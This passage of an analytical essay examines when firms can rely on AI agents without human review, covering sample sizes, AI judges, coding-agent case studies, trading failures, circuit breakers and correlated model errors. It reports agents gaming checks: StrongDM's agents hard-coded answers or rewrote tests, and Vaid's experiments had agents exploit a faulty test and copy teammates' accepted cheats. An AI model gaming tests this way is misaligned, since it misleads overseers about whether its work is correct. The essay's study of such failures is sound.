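3 / (e × v) + D years

High volume shortens the first part of this wait, and fast feedback shortens the second. At 300 refunds a day, a firm collects 3,000 cases in ten days. If nobody complains about overpayments, the firm can resolve the cases by auditing them at $3 each, or $9,000 in total. An agent that finishes ten research projects a year would need 300 years to reach 3,000, even if the firm learned immediately whether each answer was right.

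Whether an agent running a shop handles enough cases to be judged on its record depends on what counts as a case. At 50 sales a day, it completes 3,000 sales in two months, which is enough to show whether it rarely charges the wrong price. Showing whether it rarely has a ruinous month would take 250 years for the same number of cases, because each case is a month.

The refunds only need an error rate below 6%, and 50 correct refunds in a row would show that. When decisions are rarer, the model may change long before it has made enough of them to test. Anthropic, for example, went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 within months.

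### Many copies and simulated practice

Agents are easy to copy, so a firm could in principle run 300 of them and collect 3,000 projects in a year. Computing power may not be the main obstacle. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, though that is an upper limit and assumes cheap models.

But a glassware firm doesn't have 3,000 research questions. It could give the same question to 3,000 copies of the agent, which would show how consistently they answer it. The METR results suggest that a model may always succeed on one task and always fail on a similar one, so a perfect record on one question wouldn't show that the agent could answer the next. Many firms could pool the results of different projects if they agreed on what counts as a similar project and a correct answer, and disclosed their failures to one another.

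Copies can't make outcomes arrive sooner, either. If it takes three years to find out whether the firm should have made its own glasses, the first results take three years whether there is one copy or 300.

Simulations can shorten the wait. An agent could negotiate with 3,000 simulated suppliers in a day, and ordinary software could check whether it exceeded its budget or accepted a forbidden clause. A clean record would be good evidence that the agent follows those rules, at least with the kinds of supplier in the simulation. It is much harder to simulate whether the boxes will hold up in a damp warehouse, because the firm would already need to know how damp affects each supplier's cardboard.

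Someone also has to grade open-ended work. If a person takes an hour to judge each simulated research report, 3,000 reports take about a year and a half of full-time work. An AI judge could grade them overnight, but it may accept some bad reports. If an agent's true error rate is 10%, the measured rate could be 9.9% with a judge that accepts 1% of bad reports, or 0.1% with a judge that accepts 99% of them. The firm can check how often its judge accepts bad reports by having people grade a sample of the reports the judge accepted.

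## Software engineering, the closest fit for agents

Long before AI agents arrived, programmers solved part of the grading problem by writing small programs that check whether other programs work. A computer can run thousands of these checks in minutes. Programmers can also undo most of their changes. These two advantages make software engineering the open-ended work closest to meeting the five conditions. A few teams have already stopped requiring human review of the code their agents write.

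### A code change from request to release

Suppose the glassware firm wants its website to offer free shipping on orders over $100. Someone writes a request, and an agent starts work on a copy of the website's code. A version control program, usually Git, keeps every earlier version and records which lines differ in the new one.

The agent changes the shipping calculation and writes two tests. One checks that shipping is free on an imaginary $120 order, and the other checks that it still costs $8 on an $80 order. The computer also runs all the older tests, in case the change has broken something else, such as refunds.

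The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the main code. Another programmer usually reviews it. A good reviewer might ask whether a $110 order with a $20 discount code should ship free. The original request doesn't cover this case, so the agent wrote no test for it.

After the merge, many firms release new code in stages. The code first goes to perhaps 1% of customers, while monitoring software looks for crashes, failed payments or a drop in sales. If something goes wrong, the firm rolls back to the previous version.

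A staged release can greatly reduce the loss from a bug. Suppose the website takes 10,000 orders a day, 7,000 of them too small for free shipping, and a bug waives the $8 shipping charge on every order. If the firm released the change to all customers, it would lose $56,000 a day. If it started with 1% of customers and rolled back after two hours, it would lose about $47.

| Practice | Condition it helps to supply | What it can miss |
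|---|---|---|
| Version control | standardized inputs: every change is a list of altered lines | the reason for the change |
| Tests | fast outcome feedback | anything nobody thought to test |
| Staged release | small bounded loss, and feedback from real use | faults that take months to appear |
| Rollback | small bounded loss | stolen data, emails already sent |

Agents can easily supply high volume, but speed is usually not needed, since a change that adds free shipping can wait until a colleague has read the code. Human review doesn't supply any of the five conditions, but it lowers e_r, the error rate with review. The other practices are useful here because they may leave reviewers less to do.

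### StrongDM's software factory

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes an unusually thorough attempt to do without human code review. In July 2025, a three-person team at StrongDM, which Justin McCarthy co-founded, began work on software that manages users' permissions across many online services. Under the team's rules, people could neither write nor review code.

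Ordinary tests soon proved inadequate because the agents took shortcuts. An agent could pass a narrow test with code that always returned "true". In the shipping example, it could pass both tests by charging no shipping on orders of exactly $120 and $8 on all others. It could also rewrite a test stored with the code.

The team therefore wrote "scenarios", each describing something a user would do from start to finish, and often kept them where the coding agents couldn't see them. A language model judges the results. The team estimates what share of all runs would satisfy the user, instead of using a simple pass or fail.

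The software also had to work with outside services such as Slack, which limit how often a program can use them. StrongDM's agents built working copies of six of these services. Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. The copies had to be fully compatible with the code libraries that programs already use to connect to the real services. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on the copies, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live system.

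This does much to solve the problem of too few cases, because the team could collect 3,000 results in about an hour. But as with the simulated suppliers, a clean record is only as reliable as the simulation and the judge, and here it depends on how closely the copies match the real services.

The team had working demonstrations within three months. By February 2026 it had released a system of about 32,000 lines of code for storing agents' conversation histories. It had also released its coding agent as three documents that describe the program in enough detail for other people's agents to write the code. McCarthy gives no figures for defects or security problems. His account shows that such a factory can produce software, but it is weak evidence that the software is reliable.

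People still had to build and oversee the factory, and machine checking on this scale costs money. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement. Willison points out that this could add $20,000 a month per engineer, which would make the approach much less attractive. A full-time human reviewer paid $100 an hour would cost $800 a day, though the comparison is rough because the $1,000 pays for writing the code as well as checking it.

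### OpenAI's product with no manually written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that started with an empty code repository in late August 2025 and had Codex, the company's coding agent, write everything, including the tests and documentation. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and the agents had opened and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that it took a tenth as long to build as it would have taken to write by hand.

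Human review was optional. An agent checked its own change, asked other agents to review it, and revised it until they approved it. The agent then often merged the change itself.

The engineers did not read everything because there was too much code. A million lines divided among 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, and each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day. At 300 lines an hour, reading them all would have taken each engineer nearly eight hours a day.

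Lopopolo justifies the policy by saying that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". In the terms of the review test, L is low and d is high. He says the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that produced changes slowly. The product was also an internal test version, so a bug would mostly have annoyed colleagues, whereas a bug in a bank's payment system could lose customers' money.

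The engineers decided what to build, turned users' comments into criteria for success, and checked the results. When an agent got stuck, they worked out which tool or instruction it lacked and had Codex add it. They gave each change its own running copy of the product, so an agent could reproduce a bug, fix it and confirm the fix. They also set strict rules about which parts of the code could depend on which others, and enforced them with automatic checks.

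Dropping review left some of its work for humans to do later. The agents copied poor patterns already in the code, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". At 17.5 changes a week per engineer, an eight-hour Friday comes to about 27 minutes per change, which would have been enough time for a reasonable review.

The team later wrote down its rules for good code and had agents regularly look for violations. A person can check most of the fixes in under a minute. Lopopolo says nobody yet knows whether the design of such a product will stay coherent over several years, and he warns against expecting the same results without a similar investment in tools.

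Both teams started with new code and could design it for agents, but most companies have to change programs that people have been adding to for years.

### How most teams still work

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that engineers still had to approve it. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, but 1,149 technology professionals surveyed by Sonar estimated, on average, that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of code in 2025.

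The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much agents do alone. If an engineer describes each function to an agent, reads the result and asks for corrections, AI may write all the code while the engineer makes most of the decisions. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that at Google DeepMind, a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that people remained involved even where AI had automated some of the work.

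Agents are also much better at some kinds of technical work than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured what coding agents contribute to the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

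Where people still review everything, they have become the bottleneck. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google Cloud, says the slow part of her team's work shifted from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms, which found that coding agents significantly increased the amount of code developers produced but not the amount of software firms shipped. Review requests nearly doubled and review times rose 49%, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*.

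A small imbalance can cause a long delay. If a team can review 10 changes a day and its agents open 12, the backlog grows by two a day. After 50 working days it contains 100 changes, and a new one waits 10 days for review. In the review test, d has risen even though no competitor has become faster. The team can hire reviewers, limit its agents, or let some changes through unread. Engineers who face a long queue may also approve changes without reading them closely.

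### Passing tests without doing the job

Fast feedback is useful only if it measures the right thing. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of coding agents, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that each problem comes with tests that fail on the original code and should pass once the code is fixed. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because they increasingly depend on how much of the benchmark a model saw during training.

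METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined a different weakness. METR hired four active maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into an open-source project, from three of the projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. They weren't told which changes came from AI. For each change, they said whether they would merge it and, if not, why.

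The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, or about 32 of the 47. The projects had originally merged all 47, so some of the disagreement must come from reviewers' differing standards. METR adjusted for this by dividing each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across the benchmark problems, the models' adjusted acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some rejected changes were merely wordy or ignored a project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem. The Decoder emphasizes that many of the rejections were for functional errors.

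Agents may still be able to write acceptable code. In the study, they had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which a human programmer would normally get. Better instructions might have prevented many of the problems. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate is probably lower for current models.

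Even if reviewers reject many changes, whether a firm should keep review depends on what review costs and how much a bad change would cost. If review costs $30 per change and half of all reviews stop a bad change, review is worth keeping when the average bad change would cost at least $60. A bad change might well cost less than that in an experimental product that a few colleagues use, but it could cost far more in open-source software that thousands of companies depend on.

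Better benchmarks can narrow the gap between code that passes tests and code that someone would want. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the benchmark FrontierCode in June 2026. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers spent at least 40 hours each on its tasks and wrote criteria for what they would accept. These criteria can catch a brittle repair that the original tests would miss. But each set took an expert about a working week or more, which is a considerable fixed cost for a firm with hundreds of programs.

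Security flaws are harder to test for because an attacker looks for uses that the programmer never imagined. Suppose an agent adds a box for discount codes to the glassware website, and the software it writes inserts whatever the customer types directly into a database command. Ordinary discount codes work, so the tests pass. An attacker then types part of a database command into the box and gets a list of other customers' addresses. A staged release may not help, since the attacker might arrive a month later, and rolling back the software doesn't recover the stolen addresses.

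*AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) reports that in 2025 the security company Veracode found that AI-generated code passed its security checks only 55% of the time. Veracode sells security testing, and the models it tested are now old. Current models are also much better at finding flaws. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, argues in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH* that virtually no human can match them at finding and combining security holes. A firm can use this ability to check its agents' code before release, though attackers can use it too.

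### Basecamp 5 and the cost of later changes

Hansson is also chief technology officer of 37signals, which makes the project-management software Basecamp. In the same interview, from August 2026, he says that when the company was finishing Basecamp 5 in February, agents had become so good that programming seemed "solved". The company let its designers use agents to build features directly. The designers knew what they wanted and no longer had to wait for a programmer.

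The result was a lot of pull requests that could perhaps have been justified one at a time but "taken all together, destroyed the architecture of the system", or how its parts fit together. Programmers had to repair it by hand.

The glassware website could develop the same problem. One designer's agent puts the $100 rule for free shipping in the shopping cart, another's copies it into the invoices, and a third's copies it into the mobile app. All three features work, but when the firm raises the threshold to $120, someone has to find all three copies. If they miss one, some customers will see one price and pay another. A reviewer who read each pull request separately might not have objected to any of them.

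Agent-written changes can each save programming time and still slow a team down overall. If each change saves two hours of programming but makes every later change take ten minutes longer, then after n changes the team has saved 120n minutes and lost 10 × n(n − 1)/2 minutes. The savings and losses are equal at 25 changes. By the 40th, the team has saved 80 hours and lost 130.

Rollback becomes less useful too. Git can easily remove the latest change, but removing the first of 40 may break the other 39 if they build on it. The loss from each change looks bounded at the merge and grows as other code comes to depend on it. Tests don't detect this growth, because the program still does what it should.

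Hansson does not conclude that designers should leave programming to programmers. He says much has changed since February, and that the models released over the summer have made him "optional" in choosing how to write the code. In June, Russell (2026) described in *On Rails* how designers and product managers at 37signals worked directly in code, where they could easily discard an experiment and try again. Hansson also points out that the code at many successful companies is awful after thousands of people have worked on it. That is a fair baseline, though agents can produce equally bad code in weeks.

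Hansson's own habits are a better guide to what he trusts agents to do. Agents wrote all of the new code in the latest version of Omarchy, his Linux operating system. He still reviewed the overall shape of all of it and read the most critical parts line by line, but he skipped reading much of the user interface code. He also says it has been surprisingly hard to use agents to fully speed up work on Basecamp and the company's email service, Hey, which have many users and a lot of older code.

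Reviewing the overall design less often than the individual changes could make sense. If a programmer spends four hours reviewing the design after every 20 changes, that averages 12 minutes per change. OpenAI's automatic structure checks do part of this review in less time, but only for rules that the team has already written down.

### What the outages show

In a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, 81% said their organization had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). Undo, which sells debugging tools, ran the survey in July and August 2026. The leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached users before engineers fully understood it, and 79% said they were releasing software no faster than before.

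The 81% figure could reflect a low rate of incidents per change. If a company releases 1,000 AI-assisted changes in six months, and each independently has a one in 600 chance of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident is about 81%. The survey gives no comparable figure for code that people wrote. Undo also has an interest in finding that companies need better debugging.

In November 2026 a series of outages disrupted American banks, email and air travel. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the banking failures, and one in a communications system at the National Security Agency, to badly installed security patches. AI models had helped find the security flaws, and technical staff were racing to fix them before attackers could use them. AI's role in finding the flaws doesn't show that it wrote the faulty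 patches. Forlini gives no cause for the email failures or the grounded flights, and doesn't link either to AI-written code.

Security patches are one of the few kinds of code change that are urgent. Suppose a bank could cut the chance of a $1 million outage from 3% to 1% by testing a patch for three more days, saving $20,000 on average. If attackers have a 0.01% chance each day of using the flaw to cause a $10 million loss, waiting three days costs about $3,000 on average, so the bank should keep testing. If AI tools raise that daily chance to 0.1%, waiting costs about $30,000, and the bank should install the patch at once.

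An agent can install a patch on a few machines first, say 5% of them, and watch those for an hour before continuing. The wait does little harm, and a faulty patch may disrupt only a small part of the service. This works poorly when one machine controls all the others, or when the fault appears only after every machine has the patch.

Having a person approve the patch may add little protection. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the approver sees a recommendation but not the other systems that the patch will affect. Bank of America had more staff than most companies to investigate those effects. It had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors working on flaws exposed by one of Anthropic's models, and it still had an outage that week.

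## How many small errors become one large loss

Agents that share a model, an instruction or a source of data can go wrong together, much as a bank that installs a faulty patch on every machine repeats one mistake thousands of times. When this happens, a small loss per decision is a poor guide to the total loss. The calculations so far mostly assume that errors are independent, so that one wrong refund doesn't make another more likely.

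### The same average, a much worst bad day

Take 10,000 decisions, each with a 1% chance of losing $100. The expected total loss is $10,000. How far the actual total strays from that depends on the correlation between errors, written ρ. Here it runs from 0, when one error makes another no more likely, to 1, when either every decision fails or none does. If each decision's loss has variance σ² and every pair of decisions has correlation ρ, the variance of the total loss from n decisions is

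nσ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This adds up n variances, one for each decision, and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Ten thousand decisions make almost 100 million such pairs, so even with a weak correlation, the covariances soon outweigh the variances. In this example σ² is 99 (0.01 × 0.99 × 100²). The standard deviation, which is the square root of the total variance, measures how far the total typically falls from its average.

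| Correlation between errors | Expected total loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $995 |
| 0.001 | $10,000 | $3,300 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.1 | $10,000 | $31,500 |
| 1 | $10,000 | $99,500 |

If the errors are independent, the firm will almost never lose more than $13,000 in a day. A correlation of 0.1 could arise if the agent works perfectly on ten days out of 11, and on the other day a shared fault makes it get 11% of its 10,000 decisions wrong. The firm would lose about $110,000 on that day and nothing on the other ten.

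The review test uses the average loss, which is the same in every row, so it doesn't detect the difference. The average is enough for a firm that can easily afford a $110,000 loss. But a firm with $100,000 in the bank could absorb independent errors for years, while correlated errors could bankrupt it the first day they occurred.

Correlated errors also make a good record weaker evidence that an agent is reliable. The earlier rule of thumb for error-free records works only if errors are independent. The agent that fails one day in 11 has an average error rate of 1%, but it has a 39% chance of getting through any ten days without an error ((10/11)¹⁰).

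However, clustered errors are easier to find. If someone checks 50 of the first 1,000 decisions on a bad day, the chance of finding at least one error is 99.7% (1 − 0.89⁵⁰). The firm can then stop the agent after losing about $11,000 instead of $110,000. This works only if a person can check the sample and stop the agent before it makes the other 9,000 decisions.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

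Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of US stock trading, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how the loss happened.

Knight's router took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares had already traded and didn't retest Power Peg, which now had no way to stop once an order was complete.

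In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a program that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight installed the code over several days, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. On August 1 seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept trading on customer orders that were already complete. The router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

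The loss comes to about $115 per trade, close to the $100 in the example above. Knight had price limits on individual orders, but they didn't apply to these 212, and they wouldn't have restricted how many orders the router could send.

Staged release and rollback, two practices that protect software teams, both failed here. The staged release didn't reveal the problem because the fault was on the server that the release had missed. Rollback made matters worse because staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running Power Peg as well. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

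Knight also had a suitable limit, $2 million on the account where the unexplained trades collected, but had not connected it to anything, so exceeding it did not stop the router. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a screen that didn't show the limits. By the end, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold $3.15 billion of others short. At that average pace, it would have passed $2 million in about a second. If the router had stopped there and Knight had lost the same 7% of its position, the mistake would have cost about $140,000.

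A person could easily have reviewed the installation that caused the 4 million trades, though nobody could have reviewed the trades by hand. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have caught the missed server. Even a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a $460 million loss would make such a check worth $46,000. When thousands of automated decisions depend on one change to a model, a prompt or a permission, the case for human review is much stronger for that change than for the decisions.

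An earlier error could have served as a warning to Knight. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send bad orders. A rule that took effect in 2011 already required brokers to have automatic controls on their total exposure. According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, far less than the later error had cost.

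### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The crash did not require any firm's software to malfunction. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the official report by the SEC and the futures market regulator.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund's program aimed to sell 9% as many contracts as had been traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

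High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were among the first buyers. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the underlying shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The seller's rule made this worse in a busy market, because the program tried to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume. The rule treated high volume as strong demand, even if few of the buyers wanted to keep what they bought. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If traders then passed the same contracts among themselves until the volume reached 60,000, it would try to sell 5,400.

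Kirilenko and colleagues found that the intermediaries, the firms that buy and resell within the day, never held more than 6,000 contracts combined. By 2:45 the fund had sold 35,000. Buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of their level at the start of the day. The high-frequency traders didn't change how they traded as prices fell, which suggests that they kept following their usual strategies after those strategies had stopped working well.

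Then the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilized and began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling, partly because the drop had triggered customers' standing instructions to sell. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

At Knight, one fault repeated inside a single firm, which could have stopped it. In the flash crash, many programs reacted to one another. A trading firm that stops buying when its holdings reach a limit protects itself but also leaves the market with one fewer buyer, so sensible limits at every firm can make prices fall faster. Stopping the crash took a pause that applied to everyone. Conflicts can also build up inside one company, as 37signals found when its designers' agents made changes that were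 each reasonable on their own.

### Limits, circuit breakers and kill switches

A limit blocks any action that would take a total past a set amount. A circuit breaker pauses activity when something moves too far or too fast, and later lets the activity resume. A kill switch stops a system until someone decides to restart it. Knight needed a limit connected to its router. It also needed a kill switch with clear instructions, because its staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

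The E-mini pause was a circuit breaker. Many traders leave "stop" orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level and start a cascade. The exchange's software checked whether pending stop orders would move the price by more than six index points. If so, it halted trading, which gave buyers time to arrive. People could still submit, change and cancel orders during the halt, and the software then set a new price by auction.

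Regulators extended the idea to individual shares. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, a trial of single-stock pauses began in June 2010, and the SEC approved a more precise system in 2012. An SEC guide, *stock market circuit breakers*, describes the rules. Each share may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, commonly 5% or 10% either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%, except late in the afternoon. The market closes for the day if the index falls 20%.

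The glassware firm could similarly pause its refund agent after 400 refunds in a day. If complaints are independent, the daily number of refunds will usually fall within about 35 of the average of 300, so the pause would almost never happen by chance. With each refund limited to $50, it would cap a day's refunds at $20,000. But complaints are correlated too. If a warehouse ships a cracked batch, 600 customers may deserve refunds on the same day, and the pause would delay a third of them. Someone has to look at the cause before restarting the agent, which is a sensible use of their time if it happens twice a year.

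Agents at different firms that react to one another are harder to stop. If a rumor spread that a large cardboard mill was about to close, several firms' agents might order three months of boxes early. The price would jump, and other agents would take the jump as confirmation and order too. Every purchase would stay within its firm's budget. A stock exchange can pause trading because the trades pass through its computers, and an online marketplace could pause sales on its own site. But no single company could pause orders that agents send to suppliers by email.

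### Whether different models make different mistakes

A firm might try to reduce correlation by using models from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used three datasets to test how different such models are. The first contained 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The second contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. In the third, 20 models rated how well the résumé matched the job description in 1,800 pairs.

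On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and designs.

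The 60% measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it is not the ρ in the variance formula. This agreement matters most when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

They also simulated hiring, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people were presumably unsuited to the job and rightly rejected by every firm.

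A 2026 experiment gives a direct estimate of how little extra copies of one model add. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between their errors was 0.70. The number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth is

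N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

which follows from the variance formula, because it is the number of independent forecasters whose average would vary by the same amount. Ten copies were worth about 1.4 forecasters. Adding more hardly helps, since the result can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1.43 here. The market of ten chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2%), and 40 copies did no better either. Models from four different families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten varied models would be worth about 2.2 forecasters.

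Training models to produce answers that raters prefer seems to be part of the cause. Begin and colleagues compared versions of a 70-billion-parameter model before and after this training. The correlation between copies rose from 0.47 to 0.75, though accuracy also rose from 68% to 78%. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have made the models look more alike than they would on ordinary work.

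These correlations can give a rough estimate of how much an AI reviewer helps. Suppose an agent and its reviewer each answer yes-or-no questions with error rate e, and their errors have correlation ρ. Both are wrong on a share e² + ρe(1 − e) of the questions, so the reviewer is right on a share (1 − e)(1 − ρ) of the questions the agent gets wrong. The table uses an error rate of 10%.

| Reviewer | Correlation with the agent | Agent's errors that the reviewer gets right |
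|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 90% |
| A model from another family | 0.40 | 54% |
| A copy of the same model | 0.70 | 27% |

A different model is worth about twice as much as a copy in this example, but it still misses nearly half of the errors.

The models in these studies are old. Kim and colleagues' data include Llama 3.1 and 3.2, released in 2024, and most models in the betting experiment have fewer than ten billion parameters. Current models make far fewer errors, so the exact figures probably don't apply to them. But Kelly and colleagues still found repeated errors when they tested recent models on easy questions.

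Better models could also make losses rarer but more concentrated. If the error rate in the first example fell from 1% to 0.1% while the correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected loss would fall from $10,000 to $1,000, but the standard deviation would fall only from $31,500 to $17,300.

### Shared blind spots or hard questions

Models may also fail together simply because some questions are hard. This is a serious problem for *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models together would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

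But Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All three models' forecasts are compared with the same outcome, so a surprise pushes their errors in the same direction. If two people forecast the same coin tosses and their guesses vary independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.96 (0.25 / 0.26). The correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't show by itself that the models produce their forecasts in similar ways.

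*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) generalizes this objection, arguing that any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much they should agree. For example, two models that are each right on 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, are both 70% accurate overall. A baseline that uses only overall accuracy would predict that they are both right or both wrong on 58% of questions (0.7² + 0.3²). But they match on 70.5%, even if their errors are independent within each group.

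A tempting wrong answer has a similar effect. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of the models that err and the others attract 15% each, two independent models that are both wrong will agree 53.5% of the time, which is already close to the 60% on Helm.

Jo and colleagues reanalyzed Kim and colleagues' data with a baseline that accounted for question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. A second experiment showed that this correction can also remove too much, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they used only OpenAI's models, a question that all of them missed looked hard, and the similarity between the models vanished from the results. It reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues could not determine whether question difficulty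 or real similarity explained the excess agreement for Helm.

When 1,000 agents fail on the same cases, the firm loses the same amount whether they share a blind spot or the cases are hard. The best remedy depends on the cause. A firm can reduce a shared blind spot by mixing models, but if the cases are hard, it would do better to send them to a person or collect more information.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows mathematically that more training runs don't always help either. Retraining on the same data helps only when the error came from randomness in training. If a group makes up one in 1,000 loan applicants and a lender trains its models on 1,000 past cases, the data have a 37% chance of including nobody from that group. With 3,000 cases, the chance falls to 5%. If the group is missing, twenty models trained on the same data may all reject the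 same good borrower.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that can see each other's work can copy its faults. One such fault is reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied its spread in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, using six frontier models.

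Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the problem. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams of four or 16 and gave them a file showing their teammates' submissions from the previous round and whether each had been accepted. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. In further tests, Vaid traced most of this increase to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that could see an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

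This is worse than the correlation in the opening example, which left the average loss unchanged, because it also raises the average number of errors. It makes large teams riskier too. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 69%, and one accepted cheat may be enough to lead the rest to cheat.

Catching a cheat didn't always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat, almost always marked as rejected, still cheated. A rejected cheat may still show an agent how to pass a test that honest code can't. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

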